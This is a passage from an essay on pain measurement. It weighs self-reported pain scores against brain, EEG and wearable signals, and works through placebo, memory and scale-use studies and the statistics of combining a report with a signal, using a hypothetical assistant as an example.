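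Some of the response does come from expectation, and there is good evidence that expectation can change the pain itself. According to *Placebo, nocebo*, naloxone, which blocks the effects of opioids, partially blocks pain relief from placebos. It is hard to see why an opioid blocker would do this if placebos changed only what people said. *The Biology of Placebo and Nocebo Effects on Experimental and Chronic Pain* also describes increased activity in the brain's own opioid system when people expect an inert treatment to help.

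Brain scans complicate the picture. *Meta-analysis of neural systems underlying placebo analgesia from individual participant fMRI data* pooled 20 studies with 603 healthy participants and found that placebos reduced pain-related brain activity, but only slightly. The study couldn't determine whether this reflected less nociception or a change in how people felt and made decisions about the pain. In a similar collection of about 600 people, summarized in Wager's slides, placebos lowered pain ratings by 0.65 standard deviations but the NPS response by only 0.07. *Placebo treatment affects brain systems related to affective and cognitive processes* (Botvinik-Nezer, Petre and colleagues, 2024) tested 392 people with painful heat and pressure. Placebos clearly reduced reported pain but had no detectable effect on the NPS. They did affect the SIIPS and several brain regions involved in motivation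 and value.

People who report less pain on placebo may really be in less pain, even if their NPS response hasn't changed. The NPS mostly follows pain that comes from nociception, but pain is an unpleasant sensory *and emotional* experience. If a placebo makes the same sensation less distressing, the person is in less pain, and a lower score is right. Suppose the person with the bad back takes an inert pill, and their rating drops from 8 to 6 while their NPS response stays the same. An assistant that changed the 6 back to an 8 would replace a possibly accurate report of pain with an estimate of nociception.

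If expectation changes the experience itself, a signal that expectation doesn't affect misses part of what it was supposed to measure. This is a serious problem for the case for correction, because such a signal looks ideal for removing the effects of expectation from a report.

Surgical trials provide somewhat better evidence of errors in reporting. *A meta-analysis of temporal changes of response in the placebo arm* found that after sham surgery, improvements in objective outcomes faded over time, while improvements in subjective outcomes, including pain, lasted at least 12 months. Perhaps some patients kept reporting a benefit they no longer had. But the authors point out that regression to the mean could explain much of the pattern, since it has a larger effect on less reliable measures.

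### Memory

The evidence of error is much stronger for reports that rely on memory, such as "It's been an 8 all week." In *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments* (1996), Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman asked 154 people having a colonoscopy and 133 having a procedure to break up kidney stones to rate their pain every minute. When the patients judged their total pain afterwards, their judgments closely followed the pain at the worst moment and during the last three minutes. The length of the procedure made almost no difference, although some colonoscopies took 4 minutes and others more than an hour.

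This pattern is called the *peak-end rule*. In its simplest form, the rule predicts that remembered pain is the average of the worst moment and the last one. Suppose one patient's minute-by-minute pain scores are 2, 5, 8 and 7. They total 22, and the rule predicts a remembered score of (8 + 7) ÷ 2 = 7.5. A second patient has the same four minutes followed by two milder ones, at 4 and 2. This patient's scores total 28, but the predicted remembered score is (8 + 2) ÷ 2 = 5.

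Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Kahneman tested this prediction in *Memories of colonoscopy* (2003), a randomized trial with 682 patients. For half of them, doctors left the tip of the instrument in place for up to three extra minutes at the end, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. Despite the added discomfort, these patients remembered the whole experience as slightly less unpleasant, rating it 4.4 compared with 4.9 on a 10-point scale, and were slightly more likely to return for another colonoscopy.

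A 2022 meta-analysis by Balca Alaybek and colleagues, *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, supports the peak-end rule. It found a correlation of about 0.58 between the peak-end average and people's overall evaluations, which corresponds to a third of the variation. But the plain average of all the moments predicted evaluations about as well. Duration had practically no effect, so people's summaries mainly leave out how long an experience lasted.

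Any error here must be in the person's summary, because the experience is over by the time they give it. Whether the summary is wrong depends on the question. Thinking of the worst moment is a sensible way to answer "How bad was it?" but a mistaken way to answer "How much pain did you have in total?" Redelmeier and Kahneman found this mistake without using any signal. They compared people's later reports with their earlier ones, which meant trusting the earlier reports.

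### Is your 7 my 5?

Two people with equally painful backs might give different numbers because one of them saves high scores for emergencies. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, separate this problem from the question of whether the steps on a scale are equal. Even if everyone used the scale the same way, going from 7 to 8 might be a bigger change than going from 2 to 3.

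There is good evidence that the first problem is real. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (2023), Daniel Benjamin and colleagues asked more than 3,000 people online calibration questions, which have the same objective answer for everyone. They differed substantially in the numbers they chose. Correcting for these differences changed the results of some standard wellbeing analyses but not others.

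Kaiser and Lepinteur studied the second problem. They asked 1,127 people in the US and UK to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then to position sliders on a line to show how far apart the numbers had seemed. They scored each person's answers from 0 (all steps are equal) to 1 (a single step covers the whole range). Among the 883 people who passed checks for attention and comprehension, the average score was 0.174 after adjustments.

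They describe this as only mildly non-linear, which is true of the index but may understate the consequences for one person. For example, if five of a scale's ten steps are worth half a point each and the other five are worth a point and a half, its index is 0.167, slightly below the average. On that scale, a drop from 8 to 6 could be a real change of 1 point or of 3.

Unequal steps on a rating scale can reverse a comparison between groups. Suppose two patients on drug A both rate their pain a 5, and two patients on drug B rate theirs a 2 and a 9. If the steps are equal, the averages are 5 and 5.5, so drug A looks better. Suppose instead that each step up to 5 is worth 1.4 points and each step above 5 is worth 0.6, which gives an index of about 0.13. The 5s become 7s, the 2 becomes 2.8 and the 9 becomes 9.4. Drug A's average is then 7 and drug B's is 6.1, so drug B looks better.

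To find out how often this could happen in practice, Kaiser and Lepinteur reproduced 73 economics papers on wellbeing, which contained more than 28,000 estimated effects. About 25% of the results could change direction under a plausible spacing of the steps. But about 95% of the estimates originally significant at the 0.1% level stayed significant at the 5% level under any spacing that kept the numbers in order. Comparisons of size were more fragile. For instance, the estimated extra income needed to make up for unemployment depended heavily on the assumed spacing.

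Scale use is the clearest case in which the error lies in the report, since choosing a 7 instead of a 5 for the same feeling doesn't change the feeling. A signal could correct this error only if it meant the same thing in different people, and a heart rate of 80 doesn't. For one of their methods, Kaiser and Lepinteur asked people to rate their height from 0 to 10 and then give their actual height, which let them compare the steps on the scale with centimeters. Pain ratings can't be checked this way because there is no objective measure of pain to compare them with.

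People's ratings of their own feelings still predict what they later do. In *The Scientific Value of Numerical Measures of Human Feelings* (2022), Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald used surveys that followed tens of thousands of people in three countries over several decades. People who gave lower satisfaction scores were more likely to later leave their job, partner or neighborhood, and the relationship was close to a straight line. A single feelings score was also a better predictor than a combined set of economic and social variables.

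If everyone's 7 meant something completely different, this relationship would largely disappear. The nearly straight line is weaker evidence that the steps on the scale are equal, because it shows this only if the tendency to leave also rises evenly with dissatisfaction. As with pain scores, a pattern across thousands of people doesn't show what one person's number means. But the study does show that someone who discards these numbers in favor of more objective data may be discarding the more informative source.

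### Better questions

Defenders of self-report can accept most of this evidence and reply that the remedy is to ask better questions. Memory errors are the easiest to reduce. An assistant can ask about current pain several times a week and calculate the average itself, much as drug trials do with daily scores. Differences in how people use the scale matter less if the assistant compares a person's 8 only with their own earlier scores, although the steps between scores may still be unequal. It can also ask what the person could do when they last reported an 8 that they can't do today. To limit social influence, it can ask for a rating before mentioning what other patients say.

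Expectation is harder to deal with because people bring it to every question. Someone who believes in a new treatment will believe in it each time they fill in the diary. Drug trials can subtract the average effect of such beliefs, but an assistant that hears from one person can't. An outside measure would be most useful here, although this is also the case where it is least clear that the report needs correcting.

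A signal can sometimes reveal problems with diaries too. Arthur Stone and colleagues, in *Patient non-compliance with paper diaries* (2002), gave 40 people with chronic pain a paper diary in a binder with a hidden light sensor that recorded when it was open. According to the dates and times they wrote down, the patients completed 90% of their entries on schedule. According to the sensors, the true figure was 11%. Another 40 patients used an electronic diary that prompted them and didn't accept late entries, and they completed 94% on time. The sensor exposed an error in when people recorded their pain, not in how much pain they had, and a better diary fixed it.

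## The case for combining reports and signals

One way to combine a report with a signal is to use each for a different question. In the paper-diary study, for example, patients supplied the scores and a light sensor supplied the times. Another way is to merge the two into a single estimate of how much pain someone is in, as an assistant would if it heard "It's a 7" but privately worked with 6.4 because of data from the person's watch. Merging needs much stronger assumptions, and people who recommend combining reports and signals don't always specify which method they mean.

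### Woo's disagreement with Vollert

Woo agrees with Vollert and colleagues that no marker can prove or disprove someone's pain or replace the patient's report. Unlike them, he doesn't think a marker's inability to capture the whole of someone's pain makes developing markers futile or conceptually flawed.

His reason is that an incomplete model can still be useful. Psychologists and geneticists also face the obstacles that Vollert and colleagues list, such as the large differences between people, but they continue their work. For Woo, how much a marker adds to a report, and in which settings, is therefore an empirical question. This seems right, since a marker could be evidence of pain without proving it, just as a wet umbrella in the hall is evidence of rain.

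The answer to Woo's empirical question may differ from person to person. He notes that brain models that predict one patient's chronic pain have failed to predict another's.

His main example of a useful marker comes from drug trials, where expectations can affect what patients report. A marker that showed whether a drug had reached its target in the body could help researchers separate the drug's effect from other influences. Suppose patients on a new painkiller report no relief. The marker could help explain why, without anyone changing their pain scores. If the drug never reached its target, a higher dose might work. If it did, the company probably chose the wrong target.

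### The patient's account as ground truth

Djordjevic and Saab (2024) reach a similar position in *Beyond pain privacy and pain meters*. They reject the view that pain is so private that a patient's score is certain and outside evidence is irrelevant. They point out that a psychiatrist can correct a patient's sincere self-diagnosis of depression, which is also a matter of experience. They also reject the view that someone is in pain if and only if they have certain biomarkers, much as someone has high blood sugar if and only if a meter reads above a cutoff. They argue that if the biomarkers were enough, a test tube full of them would be in pain.

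Even if a marker only has to indicate pain in living people, as a defender of pain meters could argue, researchers still need some other way to establish that those people were in pain when they had the marker, and in practice they usually ask.

Djordjevic and Saab propose keeping the patient's account as the *ground truth*, the standard against which researchers judge everything else, and adding physiological measurements to it. A measurement might show what kind of disease process is involved and help a doctor choose a treatment. *Innovations in acute and chronic pain biomarkers*, a 2025 review, likewise suggests that markers could complement reports by distinguishing the mechanisms behind different chronic pain conditions. For the person with the bad back, such a marker could change the treatment without changing their rating of 8.

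If the patient's account is the ground truth by definition, it seems that no signal could measure pain better. Djordjevic and Saab can partly avoid this problem because they mean the patient's whole narrative, not a number. They consider it as absurd to reduce pain to a smiley face the patient picks as to a figure on a machine. A rating of 7 can therefore be a poor summary of what the patient would say if asked for more. Patients still value the scales, though. Djordjevic and Saab sum up what they have heard from patients and clinicians about the visual analog scale (VAS) as "We hate the VAS, but don't take it away from us!"

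### Merging two numbers into one

Physicists often have to merge measurements of one quantity from experiments that differ in precision. Lista (2016), in *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method*, describes the most popular approximate method, the best linear unbiased estimate, which dates from the 1930s. Applied to pain, it starts from two assumptions:

report = true intensity + report error

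signal estimate = true intensity + signal error

The signal estimate has to be on the same 0-to-10 scale as the report, so a model must first convert the watch data into a pain score. Suppose for now that both errors average zero over many occasions and are unrelated to each other. Call their standard deviations *r* for the report and *s* for the signal. If the signal gets weight *w* and the report gets 1 − *w*, the variance of the combined error (its standard deviation squared) is

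(1 − *w*)²*r*² + *w*²*s*²

Raising *w* shrinks the first term and increases the second. Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives the weight with the smallest total:

*w* = *r*² ÷ (*r*² + *s*²)

Each source then has a weight proportional to 1 divided by its error variance, which is why statisticians call this *inverse-variance weighting*.

Suppose the person with back pain reports a 7, with an error standard deviation of 1, and the model estimates a 4 from the watch data, with an error standard deviation of 2. The signal's weight is 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2, and the report's is 0.8. The combined estimate is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.4.

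Adding the signal lowers the typical error only from 1 point to √0.8, or about 0.89. A second report with its own independent error would lower it to about 0.71, provided the pain hadn't changed in the meantime, so the assistant might do better to ask again. The calculation also leaves out anything the assistant already knew. If the person's pain had stayed close to 7 all month, that would raise the estimate again.

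A 7 and a 4 may not conflict. With these errors, the gap between the two sources has a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.2 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, a gap of 3 points or more occurs about 18% of the time with nothing wrong in either source. A gap of 6 points or more would occur less than 1% of the time, so it would be a good reason to suspect that one of the assumptions is false.

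Someone who thinks the report should always decide can accept the formula and set *r* to 0, which gives the signal no weight. The dispute is then about how large the errors are, but only if both sources measure the same thing. If the model's 4 estimates nociception rather than pain, as the placebo studies suggest some brain markers do, averaging it with a reported 7 for pain makes little sense.

### Prejudice in the weights

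Djordjevic and Saab describe pain reports as testimony, which a listener believes to some degree. In one of their examples, a clinician gives little credence to a white working-class patient whom she considers "drug-seeking". In the formula, her *r* for that patient is too large. They argue that treating such judgments as probabilities helps identify where the error enters. Someone could at least compare an assistant's *r* across groups of patients, which is hard to do with a clinician's hunch.

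Trusting high scores less than low ones can bias the assistant's estimates. Lista shows that the method can produce a biased result when the estimated errors depend on the measured values. Suppose the true intensity is 6 and the person is equally likely to report a 5 or a 7, while the signal estimate is a correct 6 with *s* = 2. If the assistant uses *r* = 1 for the 5 and *r* = 2 for the 7, its estimates are 5.2 and 6.5. They average 5.85, so over time the assistant underestimates the person's pain even though neither source is biased.

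### When the errors are related

Reports and signals can go wrong together. Worry might lead someone to choose a higher number for the same pain and also raise their heart rate. A model that learned from people's reports may also have learned some of their errors. Nisius (2014), in *On the combination of correlated estimates of a physics observable*, derives the weights for this case. If the two errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the signal's weight becomes

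*w* = (*r*² − *ρrs*) ÷ (*r*² + *s*² − 2*ρrs*)

With *r* = 1, *s* = 2 and *ρ* = 0.5, the numerator is 1 − 1 = 0, so the signal has no weight and the combined estimate is the reported 7.

The signal can't help correct the report because its errors are typically twice as large as the report's and have a correlation of 0.5 with them. When the report is 1 point too high, the signal is also 1 point too high on average, so the gap between the two doesn't show whether the report is too high or too low.

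If the correlation rises to 0.8, the signal's weight becomes −⅓ and the combined estimate is 8, higher than either source. This follows from the assumptions because the two errors now usually go in the same direction, and the signal's error is usually larger. If the signal is well below the report, the most likely explanation is that both are too low and the signal is further off. In a simulation by Nisius with a correlation of 0.9, the true value lay between the two estimates only about 14% of the time.

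A signal given no weight can still help check whether the sources are consistent, as Valassi and Chierici (2013) point out for measurements in *Information and treatment of unknown correlations in the combination of measurements*. An assistant could leave the 7 unchanged but ask what is going on if the gap between it and the signal is very large.

Lista warns that the method is unbiased only if the errors and their correlation are known exactly. For pain they never are, because nobody can observe its true intensity. Repeated reports give a rough estimate of *r*, and comparing the signal with reports gives the spread of the gap between them. But the same spread fits different correlations, so the assistant could have years of data and still not know how much weight to give the signal. For example, if *r* is 1 and the gap has a variance of 5, unrelated errors imply *s* = 2 and a signal weight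 of 0.2, while a correlation of 0.5 implies *s* ≈ 2.6 and a weight slightly below zero.

### A bias that two sources can't locate

So far we have assumed that both errors average zero. Suppose instead that over several months the person's reports average 7 and the signal estimates average 4. Averaging over that long removes almost all the random error, so at least one source must have a consistent bias. The reports could be 3 points too high, the signal could be 3 points too low, or the reports could be 1 point too high and the signal 2 points too low. All three explanations fit the data perfectly, and more data of the same kind won't help us choose between them.

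The formula weights the reports and the signal by their precision, which doesn't depend on their bias. With a weight of 0.2 on the signal, the combined estimate is on average 0.6 of a point too low if the reports are right and 2.4 points too high if the signal is right.

Merging can therefore be worse than using the report alone. In the example with unrelated errors, adding the signal lowers the variance from 1 to 0.8, but a signal bias of *b* points adds (0.2*b*)² to the average squared error. Once *b* exceeds √5, or about 2.2 points, the bias adds more error than the lower variance removes. A bias of that size is large on a 10-point scale but not implausible for a watch that mostly measures movement and pulse.

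A third source helps only with a further assumption, such as that at most one source is biased. Three sources have three possible biases, but comparing them gives only two independent differences. With that assumption, the assistant could identify a biased source by its disagreement with the other two. For example, if the person's live-in partner also rated their pain a 7, that would suggest that the signal is too low. But partners learn about pain largely from what the other person tells them, so their ratings may share the report's bias. Similarly, a second fitness tracker would probably share the bias of the first.

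Later outcomes can provide a more independent check. Suppose that on some days the person reports a lot of pain but the signal estimate is low. If they sleep as badly after those days as after days when both are high, the signal has added little. If they sleep as well as after days when both are low, the signal deserves more weight. The test works best when the assistant hasn't acted on either source, since its advice could change how the person sleeps. It shows which source better predicts sleep, not whether the true pain intensity was 4 or 7, but a useful prediction is enough for many decisions.

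The assistant can also avoid the problem by tracking changes, as drug trials do. If the reports rise by 2 points and the signal estimates rise too, the person is probably getting worse, even if the correct level is unknown.

### Can a signal help people whom others disbelieve?

Woo thinks additional evidence could support people whose pain others doubt. He argues that their reports often fail because listeners discount them, not because patients lack the words.

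Many patients want tests for this reason. The review *Patients' perceived needs for medical services for non-specific low back pain* describes research in which people felt stigmatized because nobody could see their pain, and thought tests were very important for validating it. Patients in *Take me seriously and do something!*, a study of people awaiting an orthopedic consultation, believed that a positive scan would get them better care. *Follow-Up of a Cohort of Patients with Post-Acute COVID-19 Syndrome*, a Belgian study of long COVID, reports on 29 patients whose scans showed altered blood flow in the brain, and who were reassured that their family and employer would "finally believe them". These findings show that patients value positive results, but not that the scans are good measures of what patients feel.

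Some patients will get negative results, which can be upsetting. The back-pain review found that the lack of a definitive scan discouraged some people. *Experiences of diagnosis and treatment for upper limb Complex Regional Pain Syndrome* reports interviews with people who have this condition, which causes severe pain in a limb. One of its themes, "your scans show no reason", is about not being taken seriously.

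If a positive test result makes a person more credible, a negative result must make them less credible. In a made-up example, 700 of 1,000 claimants are in the pain they describe, and a scan is positive for 80% of them and 30% of the others. The scan is positive for 560 people in pain and 90 others, so an insurer would raise its estimate of the chance that a claimant with a positive scan is in pain from 70% to 86%. The scan is negative for 140 people in pain and 210 others, so the estimate for a claimant with a negative scan would fall to 40%. The scan helps most of the honest claimants but makes a fifth of them much less credible.

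### From complement to veto

Critics of biomarkers fear that clinicians will start by using a signal to complement a patient's report and end up trusting the signal over the report. Berryman and Di Pietro think this happened with X-rays for back pain. Djordjevic and Saab, who support research on biomarkers, also worry that a clinician with a "pain meter" might reject what a patient says because the reading doesn't match.

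Even a signal with little weight can have this effect. Suppose an insurer pays for treatment when the combined estimate is at least 6.5, and weights the report at 0.8 and the signal at 0.2. A person who reports a 7 would qualify on the report alone, but a signal estimate of 4 lowers their combined score to 6.4, so the insurer doesn't pay. For anyone who reports a 7, a signal estimate below 4.5 is in effect a veto. Someone who reports a 9 qualifies whatever the signal is, so the rule also rewards people who learn to exaggerate.

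Woo accepts that the risk is real but argues that the outcome depends less on whether markers exist than on how clinics, courts and society use them. He adds that pain assessment was biased long before biomarkers, and that avoiding new technology won't end the disbelief. Reducing it will take changes in training, health policy and social norms.

This is a fair reply to the claim that markers are bound to harm patients, but it doesn't show that good governance is likely. Woo doesn't set out specific rules or say who would enforce them, and the organizations with the most to gain from a veto are often the ones that would hold the data. In the Koch case, the scan that Davis criticizes happened to help the claimant, but an employer could have offered an equally weak one against him.

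A rule could let claimants submit a positive scan but forbid insurers from demanding a scan or counting a negative one against the claimant. This would protect people only partly, because if most people with a positive scan submit it, an insurer can guess that many of those who don't had a negative result, even if its decision never mentions this. The rule would work better if insurers had to decide claims without knowing who had been scanned, but then a positive scan couldn't help anyone.

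A private assistant has an easier task, because the person it works for can see the watch data, explain it and decide who else gets it. If the assistant merges the 7 and the 4 without telling them, they lose the chance to explain that their pulse was calm because they spent the day in bed with back pain.

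## Can a brain or body marker be more accurate than the report it was trained on?

Researchers learned to find pain in brain scans by comparing the scans with what people said they felt. In a typical experiment, they heat a volunteer's skin, ask how much it hurts and look for brain activity that rises and falls with the answers. Robinson, Staud and Price (2013) argue in *Pain Measurement and Brain Activity* that scans validated this way can't replace reports. They were responding to hopes for such a replacement in several publications, including a 2011 text from the US National Institutes of Health that called self-report scales unsuitable for rigorously evaluating treatments.

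Part of their argument is that thoughts, feelings and expectations affect pain, so a brain measure that stayed the same when these changed would be less trustworthy than the person's report. They add that if the measure matched the report perfectly, researchers could save time and money by asking the person. But a marker could also disagree with reports mainly where the reports are wrong. Whether a model trained on reports can become such a marker depends on what kind of errors the reports contain.

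### Random error

Suppose a farmer's scale gives readings that are randomly off by about 10 grams. She weighs 5,000 eggs on it, measures each egg's length and width, and fits a formula that predicts the scale's reading from those measurements. The scale reads too high about as often as too low, so its errors mostly cancel out in the fitting. The formula might then predict a new egg's true weight to within 3 grams, which is more accurate than the readings she used to build it.

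Robinson, Staud and Price say that the reliability of reports and the reliability of imaging together limit how valid a marker can be. This limit applies to the marker's correlation with the *reports*. Similarly, the farmer's formula can't match the scale's readings perfectly, because the readings contain noise that nothing about the egg predicts. But the limit doesn't apply to the formula's correlation with the egg's true weight.

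For pain, assume that a report equals the true intensity plus a purely random error. We can then work out when a marker follows the true intensity more closely than a single report does:

1. Reliability is the share of the variation in reports that is not random error. It equals the square of the correlation between reports and true intensity, so the report's own correlation with pain is √reliability.
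2. If the marker's errors are unrelated to the report's errors, the noise in the reports weakens the marker's correlation with them by the same factor. The marker's correlation with the report is its correlation with pain × √reliability.
3. The marker beats the report if its correlation with pain is above √reliability. Multiplying both sides by √reliability turns this into a condition that researchers can check: the marker's correlation with the report must be above the reliability.

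If a report's reliability is 0.8, its correlation with true pain is √0.8, or about 0.89. Even a perfect marker would have a correlation of only 0.89 with the reports. A marker is more accurate than a single report if its correlation with reports is between 0.80 and 0.89. A marker with a correlation of 0.85 with reports would have a correlation of 0.85 ÷ 0.89, or about 0.95, with pain. If its correlation with reports were 0.65, its correlation with pain would be about 0.73, below the report's 0.89.

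A marker has to be more accurate to outperform the average of several reports than to outperform a single one. If single reports have a reliability of 0.8, the average of two has a reliability of 0.89 and the average of three has 0.92, provided the pain stays the same and the errors are independent. The marker with a correlation of 0.85 would be more accurate than the average of two reports but less accurate than the average of three.

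A marker also has to be reliable itself. Its correlation with reports can't exceed the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If a scan has a reliability of 0.5 and the report has 0.8, the highest possible correlation is √0.4, or about 0.63. No analysis can raise it to the 0.8 the scan would need to match the report's accuracy. In general, a marker must be more reliable than the report to be more accurate. Robinson's group found functional MRI less reliable than ratings. In *Reply*, a letter to the group, Wager and Woo (2016) agree that brain-imaging studies have paid too little attention to measurement quality.

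Researchers can also underestimate how reliable a report is. They often estimate reliability by asking people twice and treating any disagreement as error. But Robinson, Staud and Price point out that pain itself varies, so some of the disagreement is real. Suppose ratings taken an hour apart have a correlation of 0.7, partly because some people's pain changed in between. The true reliability might be 0.85, and a marker with a correlation of 0.75 would wrongly appear better than the report.

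### Bias

Robinson, Staud and Price argue that about half of the variation in reports of clinical pain is predictable, and that whatever is predictable can't be error. This is true of random error, but bias can be predictable, as when a bathroom scale always reads 2 kilograms too high.

A model trained on self-reports will learn their systematic errors. Most such models estimate the average report of people with a given pattern of brain activity. Random errors cancel out in that average, but a bias remains if it is correlated with something in the brain data. Suppose worried patients rate the same pain 1 point higher than calm patients do, and worry is visible on a scan. Among people whose true pain is a 6, the model will predict a 7 for the worried ones and a 6 for the calm ones. Its predictions will be less noisy than the reports but just as biased. If everyone's ratings are too high by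 the same amount, the model's predictions will be too high by that amount, whatever the scan shows.

Consistent bias also makes the reliability bar less trustworthy, because it makes repeated reports agree and so raises their reliability. Suppose real differences in pain account for 60% of the variation in reports, consistent bias for 20% and random error for 20%. The reliability is 0.8, but the report's correlation with pain is only √0.6, or about 0.77. A marker that responds twice as strongly to the bias as to the pain, perhaps because worry is easier to see on a scan, would correlate with reports at about 0.85, which is above the bar, but with pain at only 0.65, considerably worse than the report. An insurer could sincerely but wrongly believe that this marker was better than asking patients.

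Researchers could avoid the bias by training the model on something other than reports, such as the temperature of the heat. But this would produce a marker of the stimulus, and two people can feel different amounts of pain at the same temperature. *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain* similarly argues that a brain measure tracks perceived pain only if it accounts for how subjective pain is.

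Thermometers are an encouraging precedent for pain markers, because they replaced a hand on the forehead as the way to check for a fever. An IASP post considers this analogy and argues that brain scans can't replace subjective measures of pain, even in principle. Unlike pain, temperature has agreed effects that don't depend on how warm anything feels. Ice melts and mercury expands, so scientists could find errors in both their thermometers and their sense of touch. Without such an effect for pain, researchers can still remove random error from reports, but it is much harder to tell whether they have removed the bias.

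A marker trained on reports can therefore be more accurate than those reports, at least in principle. The claim that reports should always take priority over markers has to be supported by evidence of how well markers perform, not by the fact that they were trained on reports.

### Models fitted to one person

The Neurologic Pain Signature, introduced in 2013, is the best-known brain marker of pain. When Wager and colleagues applied heat to healthy volunteers' forearms, the signature distinguished painful heat from harmless warmth with a sensitivity and specificity of at least 94%. But someone with chronic back pain needs a marker that can distinguish pain rated 6 from pain rated 8 when no heat is applied.

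Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized brain decoding of spontaneous pain in individuals with chronic pain*, tried to build a brain marker of pain by studying a few people closely. The senior author, Woo, had argued against Vollert that imperfect markers can still be useful. The team recruited three women in South Korea with fibromyalgia and scanned one 23 times and another 28 times over more than half a year. In each session, the women spent three 10-minute periods moving a bar on a screen to show how much pain they felt. Before the second period, one tightened her muscles and the other raised her legs to make their pain vary.

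The researchers trained a separate model for each woman on how activity in about 500 brain regions rose and fell together. They tested each model on sessions left out of its training. For one-minute averages, the correlation between predicted and reported pain was 0.40 for the first woman and 0.51 for the second. For averages over a whole session, it was 0.61 and 0.65. The models could also separate high-pain from low-pain sessions, with an AUC of 0.87 for the first woman and 0.93 for the second.

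These results are impressive for ongoing pain, but they don't reach the bar. If the reports have a reliability of 0.8, a correlation of 0.65 with them implies that the model accounts for about 53% of the variation in true pain, compared with 80% for a single report. The real bar is probably higher, because averaging half an hour of continuous ratings should remove much of their random error. The estimates are also uncertain. For the first woman's session averages, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.17 to 0.89, so the marker could be nearly useless or excellent.

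A less accurate marker can still add a little information to the report, as the watch data did in the weighting example. If the errors were independent, combining a single report with this model would raise the share of variation accounted for from 80% to about 84%, while combining it with a second report instead would raise it to 89%.

There is also direct evidence that a model can learn about the act of reporting instead of the pain. The women watched the rating bar as they moved it, so Lee and colleagues excluded brain regions involved in vision from their main models. In their supplement, they trained models on only those regions, and these models also predicted the ratings. For the second woman's one-minute averages, the confidence interval for the correlation was 0.56 to 0.76, compared with 0.37 to 0.63 for the main model. Her visual cortex is very unlikely to have been the best source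 of information about her pain, so the obvious explanation is that the models were picking up the position of the bar.

The researchers then applied both kinds of model to scans from before the rating task, when there was no bar on the screen. The main models' predictions still correlated clearly with the ratings the women gave soon afterwards, but the vision-only models' predictions did not. This is good evidence that the main models detect more than the bar, but it doesn't show that they detect pain specifically. The women did no comparison task without pain, so the models may use signals related to memory, attention or the effort of judging one's own pain, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge.

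Each woman's model failed when applied to the other, with correlations close to zero or slightly negative. The first woman's model relied heavily on brain regions associated with memory, and the second's on regions associated with movement and touch. An earlier signature, designed to work for everyone, failed in both women. This supports another argument by Robinson, Staud and Price, that different brain activity can produce the same pain. One of their examples is that people missing half of the brain can still locate and rate pain on both sides of the body.

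The third woman completed only 12 sessions, and her model did no better than chance. The small amount of data may explain this more than anything about her brain, since models trained on only the first 12 sessions of the other two women also failed. Someone who wanted a personal marker would therefore have to rate their pain through many scanning sessions. The second woman supplied 14 hours of continuous ratings.

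This creates a problem for using imaging to estimate pain in people who can't describe it, which Robinson, Staud and Price consider a possible future use. If a model has to learn from a person's own reports, it can't be built for an infant or for someone who has never been able to communicate. It might work for someone who expects to lose their speech to an illness and records enough data beforehand, provided the illness doesn't also change how their brain responds to pain.

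### One model for everyone

EEG is cheaper and more portable than MRI, so an EEG marker that worked for everyone could be very useful. Bott, Zebhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring electroencephalographic chronic pain biomarkers*, combined recordings from 614 people with chronic pain in five countries, about two-thirds of whom had back pain. They looked for patterns in 119 people from Munich, then checked them in the other 495. Standard EEG features that earlier studies had linked to chronic pain, such as the strength of particular brain rhythms, had no replicable relationship with how much pain people reported. Connections between brain networks were related to reported pain in the pooled data, but individual findings from Munich often failed to replicate elsewhere.

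One explanation was that the methods were too simple. Bott, Turgut and colleagues tested this in *Exploring Electroencephalography for Chronic Pain Biomarkers* (2026) by trying 72 configurations of nine kinds of model on recordings from 623 people, mostly from the same collection. Some models used features the researchers had chosen in advance. Others were large neural networks, some of them already trained on huge amounts of unlabeled EEG data. The best correlation with reported pain was 0.15, from a conventional model of how signals from different regions vary together. Because this was the best of 72 attempts, even 0.15 may be slightly too high.

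A correlation of 0.15 is almost useless for estimating one person's pain. Suppose patients' scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. Guessing the group average for everyone gives a typical error of 2 points, and using the EEG reduces it to 1.98. If someone's EEG is one standard deviation toward the painful end, the best estimate of their pain rises by only 0.3 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the EEG would identify which of two random patients reports more pain about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

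Noise in the reports can't explain such a low figure. Even if their reliability were only 0.5, a correlation of 0.15 with the reports would imply a correlation of just 0.21 with true pain.

The researchers also tested their methods by using the same kinds of model to predict people's ages from the recordings, with a correlation of up to 0.53. This rules out useless recordings or broken software. The comparison is imperfect because people know their age exactly, and the features that best predicted age were not the ones that best predicted pain.

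Bott and colleagues offer several explanations for the poor result. The recordings they analyzed were less than 2 minutes long, each person gave a single pain rating, and the patients had many different conditions. People also use rating scales differently, and those differences may not show up in resting brain activity. Lee and colleagues mostly avoided this last problem by comparing each woman only with herself. Bott and colleagues recommend following individuals over time.

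Another proposed EEG marker did no better. *Assessing the balance between excitation and inhibition in chronic pain* compared 149 people with chronic pain and 115 healthy people on an EEG feature that may reflect how excitable the brain is. The feature didn't differ between the groups or correlate with pain intensity.

### Adding the spinal cord

Most scans for pain leave out the spinal cord, although nociceptive signals from most of the body pass through it on the way to the brain. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A corticospinal signature for interindividual pain sensitivity*, scanned the brain and the spinal cord in the neck together while people rested. They trained a model on 54 healthy people to predict heat pain threshold, the temperature at which heat starts to hurt. This threshold is also a kind of report, since people indicate when the pain begins.

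In 36 new healthy people, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.45 with the measured heat thresholds. The model also predicted pain scores in two groups of patients, with a correlation of 0.49 in 22 people with diabetes and chronic pain, and 0.64 in 24 people with pain related to shingles. Surprisingly, the model did better on shingles pain than on heat thresholds in healthy people, which it was trained to predict. With groups this small, chance is a plausible reason.

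Lin and colleagues also tested whether changing the marker changes pain. They used magnetic pulses to stimulate the part of the brain that controls movement. Among 30 people who had real stimulation, changes in the marker correlated with changes in pain at 0.55. Among 28 people who had sham stimulation, the correlation was 0.22 and not statistically significant. The researchers take this as evidence of a causal link, but a difference of this size could easily arise by chance in groups this small.

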